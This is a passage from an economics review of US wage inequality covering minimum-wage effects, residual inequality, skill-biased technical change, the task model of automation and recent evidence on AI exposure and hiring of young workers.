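DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux simulated 1988 wages as if the minimum wage had kept its 1979 purchasing power. They assumed that the higher minimum would have eliminated no jobs and left the wages of anyone already earning more unchanged. Katz and Autor reported that the falling minimum explained most of the growth in the 50-10 gap, the difference in log wages between the median worker and the worker at the 10th percentile. Autor, Manning and Smith (2016), in *The contribution of the minimum wage to US wage inequality*, interpreted the same results as showing that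 the minimum explained at most 40 to 65 percent of that growth.

David Lee instead compared low-wage and high-wage states. In 1979 the federal minimum was at the 28th percentile of women's wages in Mississippi but at the 12th in the typical state. Lee measured how tightly the minimum constrained pay in each state by subtracting the log of the state's median wage from the log of the minimum. Wages in the lower half of the distribution were much more compressed where this "effective minimum" was high. Lee inferred from this that the falling minimum caused essentially all of the growth in the 50-10 gap from 1979 to 1988. His method allowed for spillovers, meaning raises for workers who already earned more than the minimum.

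The inference requires low-wage and high-wage states to have had similar underlying inequality. Lee's evidence for this was that the effective minimum had little relation to inequality in the upper half of the distribution, which a minimum wage should not affect. Autor, Manning and Smith tested the assumption directly with the gap between the 40th and 60th percentiles, which the minimum also does not affect, and found that high-wage states were more unequal.

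They identified another bias, which arises because the median wage enters both of Lee's measures. Suppose a sampling error makes a state's median appear 3 log points too high in one year. The measured 50-10 gap widens by 3 points and the effective minimum falls by 3, so a lower minimum appears to go with greater inequality although neither has actually changed. In the lower half of the distribution, this error and the difference between states both exaggerate the effect of the minimum. In the upper half they offset each other, which could explain why Lee's check revealed no problem.

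Autor, Manning and Smith instead used changes in the minimum wages set by states, and allowed each state its own level and trend of inequality. Few states had set a minimum above the federal one before the late 1980s, so they needed data up to 2012 to get usable estimates. The 50-10 gap among women grew by nearly 25 log points from 1979 to 1989. They estimated that it would have grown by 11 to 15 with a constant minimum, so the falling minimum explains 40 to 55 percent of the increase. It explains 30 to 40 percent for men and women together and very little for men alone. Using Lee's approach on the same data, they estimated that women's inequality would have grown by only 3 log points with a constant minimum.

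Their approach is limited because most of the state increases came after the 1980s. The calculation therefore assumes that wages responded to inflation eroding the minimum wage in the same way that they later responded to states raising it.

Even the smaller estimates may be too high. No more than about 6 percent of men's working hours were paid at or below the minimum in any year, so the minimum could change men's 10th percentile only through spillovers, meaning effects on wages above the minimum. Autor, Manning and Smith showed that misreporting could look like spillovers, because some people who earn the minimum tell the survey that they earn slightly more. They could not rule out that such errors explained all the apparent spillovers. But some spillovers are real, since they also cite a study of one large retailer that automatically gave raises to workers earning up to 15 percent above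 a new minimum.

### Inequality among similar workers

The minimum wage also became part of a dispute over residual inequality, the differences in pay among workers with the same education and experience. Lemieux's *Increasing Residual Wage Inequality* (2006) argued that much of the apparent growth in residual inequality came from the workforce becoming older and better educated.

Pay varies more among experienced graduates than among young people who left school early. In the 2005 version of the article, the variance of men's log wages within a group ranged from about 0.10 for high school dropouts with up to ten years of experience to about 0.40 for the most experienced workers with postgraduate education. If 10 percent of the workforce moved from the first group to the second, the average variance within groups would rise by 0.03, even if pay became no more unequal in either group.

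The residual variance of men's wages rose by 0.041 between 1973–75 and 2000–02. When Lemieux held the mix of education and experience at its 1973–75 level, the variance rose by only 0.012, so the changing mix accounted for almost three quarters of the increase. That share depends on the mix chosen, because the 2003 mix gives more weight to college graduates, whose pay had become much more unequal. With the 2003 mix, composition explained about half of the growth from 1973 to 2003 for men and a third for women.

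Lemieux also questioned the March survey behind Katz and Autor's main results. About 60 percent of workers are paid by the hour, but the March survey collects their total earnings for the previous year, which they report less accurately than an hourly rate. As hourly pay became more common, these errors made residual inequality appear to grow faster than it did. Using surveys that record hourly rates directly, Lemieux found that residual inequality accounted for 43 percent of the growth in the variance of men's wages from 1973 to 2003, even before adjusting for workforce composition. Katz and Autor had estimated about 60 percent for 1963 to 1995, using weekly pay.

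After the adjustment, all the growth in residual inequality occurred in the 1980s. Lemieux saw this as evidence against a continuing rise in demand for skill. He thought the timing better fit the minimum wage, which lost value in the 1980s and regained some of it in the 1990s. A regression using only the real minimum wage and a time trend tracked the adjusted variance closely, with R² of 0.81 for men and 0.88 for women. But a close fit between two series over 31 years is weak evidence of cause, and Autor, Manning and Smith later found that the minimum wage had little effect on men's inequality.

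In reply to this and similar arguments, Autor, Katz and Kearney (2005), in *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality*, examined the two halves of the wage distribution separately. Among men, the gap between the 90th percentile and the median grew by about 1 log point a year from 1980 to 2005, and rapidly even after they adjusted for changes in the makeup of the workforce. The gap between the median and the 10th percentile mostly stopped growing after 1987. They agreed that the falling minimum wage had widened the lower half in the 1980s, but it could not have caused 25 years of widening above the median. Changes in the workforce had also raised residual inequality mainly in the lower half, where they hid a narrowing of pay differences among similar workers.

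Lemieux's own results support part of this reply. After he adjusted for composition, all the remaining growth in the residual 90-10 gap was above the median. His findings leave less residual inequality to explain and make the minimum wage a plausible cause of changes near the bottom, but the growth at the top still needs another explanation.

### Why unions and minimum wages weakened

The decline of an institution may itself have been a response to the market, though all these estimates treat it as a cause of inequality. Katz and Autor pointed out that unions find it harder to limit wage differences when supply and demand are widening them. Skilled workers can gain more by bargaining separately, and employers have more reason to resist a common pay scale. Union membership fell in most rich countries in the 1980s, which Katz and Autor thought might be "no accident". They also saw Sweden's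 retreat from national bargaining and France's shift toward company agreements as partly responses to economic change.

The same could be true of the minimum wage. If demand for low-wage workers was falling, keeping the real minimum constant would have eliminated more jobs, and Congress may have let it fall for that reason. Employment patterns give this some support. A lower minimum should, if anything, have made employers more willing to hire low-wage workers. Their employment instead fell relative to that of other workers in the 1980s, so something else was reducing demand for them.

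Autor, Manning and Smith argued that the political process of raising a minimum wage takes so long that states are unlikely to be responding to current conditions. This makes their estimate of the minimum wage's effect more credible, but it does not explain why Congress left the federal minimum unchanged for nine years. If Congress did so because demand was falling, part of the effect they attribute to the minimum wage began in the labor market.

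Comparing Canada with the United States partly tests whether market pressure explains the decline of unions. Katz and Autor thought that technology and trade had probably affected the two countries in similar ways, so market pressure alone would have weakened unions about equally in both. Unions declined much more in the United States, so national laws and politics probably mattered too.

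## Skill-biased technical change and later accounts of automation

Trade and weaker institutions explain part of the growth in American pay inequality, but neither accounts for the long rise in demand for educated workers. Katz and Autor attribute most of that rise to skill-biased technical change. The term covers new machines, production methods and ways of organizing work that raise demand for more-skilled workers relative to less-skilled workers when relative wages are unchanged. Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz (2013) point out in *Assessing the Job Polarization Explanation of Growing Wage Inequality* that it excludes cheaper communications and transport that let firms move production abroad, which economists count as globalization. No survey measures skill bias directly, so the case for it begins with where the additional graduates worked.

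### Demand within industries

Demand for graduates can grow because the economy shifts toward industries that employ many of them, or because individual industries shift their mix of workers toward graduates. If the economy had only shifted between industries, growing industries would have bid up graduates' pay, and every industry would have responded by employing relatively fewer of them.

Between 1968 and 1988, the college-equivalent share of labor rose in every broad industry that Katz and Autor examined, and from 26.7 to 43.6 percent in the whole economy. Over the same years, employment shifted from manufacturing toward finance, professional services, trade, education and welfare.

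A standard calculation separates the two kinds of change. Let E be an industry's share of all labor and s the college share of labor within it. Adding up over industries,

change in overall college share = Σ(average s × change in E) + Σ(average E × change in s)

where each average is taken over the first and last years. The first sum is the movement between industries, and the second is the change within them.

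Suppose factories and offices each employ half of all workers, and graduates make up 10 percent of factory workers and 40 percent of office workers. Later, factories employ 40 percent of workers, and the graduate shares have risen to 20 and 50 percent. The overall graduate share has risen from 25 to 38 percent. Of the 13 points, 3 come from workers moving into offices and 10 from the higher graduate shares within factories and offices. The same calculation, applied to Katz and Autor's industry table, attributes about 3 of the 17 points to movement between industries and 14 to change within them.

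These figures show where the additional college workers went, which is not quite the same as demand for them. In the 1970s graduates were becoming cheaper to hire, so industries had reason to hire more of them even without new technology. The 1980s provide stronger evidence of rising demand, because industries kept raising their college share while graduates became more expensive.

To turn the split into a measure of demand, Katz and Autor assumed an elasticity of substitution of 1, both between the two kinds of worker and between the products that consumers buy. Growth in demand then equals growth in the relative wage bill. If college equivalents receive a share Y of all pay, a small change in Y changes log relative demand by

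change in D = change in Y / [Y(1 − Y)]

When Y is one half, each additional percentage point of the wage bill corresponds to a 4 log point increase in demand. The sums above divide that increase into changes within industries and changes between them. *Computing Inequality* (Autor, Katz and Krueger, 1998) applied this method to detailed industries from 1960 to 1996. Changes within industries accounted for most of the growth in demand for college workers, particularly after 1970.

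A change within an industry need not be technological. A clothing company that sends its sewing abroad and keeps its designers raises its graduate share without adopting new technology. Demand may also shift among the many products grouped into one industry. Two findings limit these explanations. Studies of individual manufacturing plants found that most of the change took place inside plants. Eli Berman, John Bound and Zvi Griliches concluded that foreign outsourcing was too small, at least through the 1980s, to be the main cause.

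Berman, Bound and Stephen Machin also found that largely the same manufacturing industries were raising their skill levels fastest in all the advanced countries they studied. These industries included machinery, electrical machinery, and printing and publishing, where government case studies had described major labor-saving innovations. A technology that spread across countries would produce this pattern, but a change in one country's unions or tax laws would not.

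### The evidence on computers

Katz and Autor expected computers to shift demand toward graduates in two ways. Computers could replace people directly, mostly in clerical and production jobs, because simple, repetitive tasks were the easiest to computerize. They could also give managers and professionals more information for developing products and tailoring services to customers.

The share of Americans who used a computer at work rose from 25 percent in 1984 to 47 percent in 1993. In four data sets, Autor, Katz and Krueger found faster skill upgrading in more computer-intensive industries, which increased their shares of managers and professionals and reduced their shares of clerical and production workers. In the working-paper version, Autor, Katz and Krueger (1997) estimated that computers might explain as much as 30 to 50 percent of the increase in the growth rate of demand for skill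 since 1970.

Causation could also run the other way, since an industry that hires more graduates for some other reason will probably buy them computers. But investment in computers and research predicted faster skill upgrading in later years, which gives some support to a causal effect. Computer use also predicted upgrading better than imports or outsourcing did, although export growth was associated with upgrading too. Mark Doms, Timothy Dunne and Kenneth Troske found faster upgrading in manufacturing plants that invested more in computers, but little relation between upgrading and the number of automation technologies on the factory floor.

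Some economists looked for evidence of skill-biased technical change in the pay of computer users. Among workers with similar measured characteristics, those who used a computer earned 17 log points more than others in 1984 and 20 more in 1993. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke questioned this evidence in a 1997 article subtitled *Have Pencils Changed the Wage Structure Too?*, because any tool that better-paid people tend to use will appear to raise pay.

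Katz and Autor argued that this dispute could not settle whether computers had widened the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers. If computers raise demand for skilled workers, firms without computers have to match what other firms pay those workers. Equally skilled people then earn the same whether or not they use a computer, even if computers have widened the gap.

### A long trend or an acceleration?

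Katz and Autor distinguished two hypotheses that other writers often confused. One is that technology, including new equipment and new forms of organization, is probably the most important cause of the long-run growth in demand for educated workers. The other is that technology's effect on demand recently became stronger, and that this explains why inequality rose so much in the 1980s.

Katz and Autor considered the first hypothesis well supported. Besides the evidence from industries, Claudia Goldin and Katz had shown that electricity and continuous-process production raised demand for educated workers in American manufacturing between 1909 and 1929. But new technology does not always have this effect. Nineteenth-century factories, for example, replaced skilled artisans with less-skilled workers.

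The evidence that growth in demand for skilled workers accelerated was weaker. In the two-group equation, this growth sped up in the 1980s and slowed in the 1990s. Within industries, it sped up earlier, between the 1960s and the 1970s, and stayed high through the mid-1990s, with the increase concentrated in the most computer-intensive sectors. Katz and Autor suggested that the acceleration began in the 1970s, but that the large number of baby-boom graduates delayed its effect on wages.

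They also considered an explanation for the 1990s. Educated workers may be especially useful while a technology is new and firms are learning to use it. Demand for them would then depend on the pace of innovation and would slow as computers became routine. But on this theory, demand for graduates could keep growing for a century only if innovation kept getting faster.

Acemoglu (2000), in *Technical Change, Inequality, and The Labor Market*, named the two positions the "steady-demand" and "acceleration" hypotheses and favored the second. He pointed out that returns to schooling had risen over thirty years despite unusually rapid growth in the supply of educated workers. In his view, the growth in supply helped cause the rise in returns. Inventors can sell more machines designed for skilled workers when there are more such workers, so a large generation of graduates first lowers the college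 premium and later raises it by directing invention toward technology that skilled workers use. This fits the premium's fall in the 1970s and its rise in the 1980s. It may also explain the deskilling of the nineteenth century, when migration from Ireland and the countryside filled English cities with unskilled labor.

David Card and John DiNardo challenged the technological explanation more broadly in 2002. As Mishel and colleagues recount, they pointed out that inequality grew more slowly in the 1990s even though computers continued to spread, and that differences by sex, race and age did not fit the theory. The gap between the median worker and the worker at the 10th percentile narrowed in the 1990s, although a general rise in the value of skill should have widened it. David Howell had already observed that inequality increased most between 1979 and 1982, before personal computers had transformed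 workplaces.

In reply, Autor, Katz and Kearney, in *The Polarization of the US Labor Market*, added data on job growth to their evidence that wage inequality had stopped growing in only the lower half of the distribution. In the 1980s, the better an occupation paid, the faster its employment grew, but in the 1990s employment grew faster in high-paid and low-paid occupations than in those in the middle. A technology that replaced workers in the middle could explain both findings. They still treated technology as a cause, but dropped the idea that it always favors the more skilled of any two workers.

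### From types of worker to tasks

Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had proposed such a mechanism in 2003. They started from the tasks that make up a job and asked which a computer could perform by following explicit rules. In the 1970s, bookkeeping and long-distance truck driving both employed people with a high school education. By the early 2000s, computers did much of the bookkeeping but very little of the driving. A worker's schooling therefore did not determine whether a computer could take over the job. Katz and Autor had made a similar observation about repetitive tasks, but their equation included only two kinds of worker and no tasks.

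In 2011, in a later volume of the *Handbook of Labor Economics*, Acemoglu and Autor set out what this two-group model could not explain. With only two groups, it has no middle that can shrink while both ends grow. It also has difficulty explaining why less-educated men's real wages fell. In Katz and Autor's production function, the wage of high school equivalents is

wh = (1 − α) × b^ρ × Nh^(ρ − 1) × Q^(1 − ρ)

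Making college workers more productive raises total output, Q, and, since ρ is less than 1, it also raises the high school wage, wh. For example, giving an engineer better equipment makes a technician more valuable too. When the elasticity of substitution is above 1, a rise in b, the productivity of high school workers, also increases their pay. In that case, technology can widen the pay gap between the groups but cannot lower either group's pay.

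The exception is α, the share of work that goes to college equivalents. If α rises from 0.50 to 0.55 and output stays the same, wh falls by 10 percent. Acemoglu and Autor's standard version of the model holds α fixed and lets technology change only a and b. The task model can be read as a detailed theory of what changes α, with machines added as a third input that can take over the work.

In the task model, firms assign each task to whichever worker or machine can do it most cheaply. In a simple version, spending is spread evenly over all tasks, and a group's average wage is

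w = S × Q / N

where S is the share of tasks the group performs and N is the number of workers in it. Suppose automation reduces a group's share of tasks from 40 to 36 percent and the savings raise output by 3 percent. The group's wage falls by about 7 percent. Output would have to grow by 11 percent to prevent any loss.

If machines take over tasks in middle-paid jobs, such as keeping records and operating standard equipment, the displaced workers compete for higher-paid and lower-paid jobs. Many cannot easily move up, so employment grows in low-paid work that is hard to automate, such as cleaning and caring for people.

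Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated the size of this effect in 2022. They measured how heavily each demographic group had specialized in routine jobs in industries where labor's share of income later fell. They attributed at least half of the changes in relative wages between groups since 1980 to tasks lost to automation. Their approach measures exposure to automation separately from wages, whereas Katz and Autor inferred demand from wages and employment, but it still has to distinguish automation from other causes of a falling labor share.

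Lawrence Mishel, John Schmitt and Heidi Shierholz, then at two left-leaning research institutes in Washington, accepted Acemoglu and Autor's criticism of the two-group model but thought the task model failed as well. They found that middle-wage occupations had been shrinking since at least 1950, decades before inequality began to rise. The decline was also smooth, so it could not easily explain why the gap between the median and the 10th percentile widened sharply from 1979 and then began to narrow around 1987.

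The theory fits later decades no better. In the 2000s, employment grew relatively quickly in the lowest-paid occupations but was flat in the middle and at the top. Low-wage occupations gained employment share in both the 1980s and the 2000s while pay at the bottom fell. Their employment share and pay rose together only in the 1990s. Service occupations, on which some versions of the theory rely, employed less than 13 percent of workers in 2007, and their share had grown by only 2.1 percentage points since 1979.

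Mishel and colleagues also found almost no relation between an occupation's growth and the change in its average wage. This is weaker evidence against the automation account than it appears, because if automation removes the least-skilled clerks first, the average pay of those who remain can rise while the pay for any given clerk's work falls. Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparison of demographic groups partly avoids this problem because people do not leave their group when they lose a job. But Mishel and colleagues also found that a large and growing share of the increase in wage variance occurred within detailed occupations, and a theory about tasks moving between occupations explains little of that share.

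### Artificial intelligence and young workers

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) has adopted the task approach. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, ranked occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They used records from ADP, a large payroll company, to follow 3.5 to 5 million workers each month.

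Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as it did in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The study found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no widespread job loss across the economy.

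The two-group equation would largely miss this change. A 23-year-old programmer and a 45-year-old engineering manager both count as college equivalents, so lower demand for one and higher demand for the other would offset each other. The gap also appears in occupations that do not require a degree. Card and Thomas Lemieux's version of the model, which treats younger and older graduates as different kinds of labor, would capture the change better.

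To examine the mechanism, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do, separating requests to do a task from requests for help with it. Where the first kind of use was one standard deviation higher, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. Where the second kind was more common, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. One possible reason is that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice. Such replacement would affect the main thing new graduates have to offer, whereas earlier computers mostly took over work that required less schooling.

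The evidence does not yet establish that AI caused the gap. Employment in more and less exposed occupations followed different paths before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Adjusting for how many graduates each occupation employs also weakens the result. In the study's main sample, employment growth for young workers was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, but the adjustment reduces the difference to 9.1 points, with a standard error of 5.3. Something else may have reduced hiring in graduate occupations, or the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, since AI can do many of the tasks in those occupations. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reports that other studies have found similar declines in hiring of exposed young workers in the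 United States and Britain, beginning in 2022.

The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring. Separations did not rise, and the adjustment has not come through base pay. The college wage premium compares the wages of people who have jobs, so it does not directly measure the effect on graduates who are not hired.
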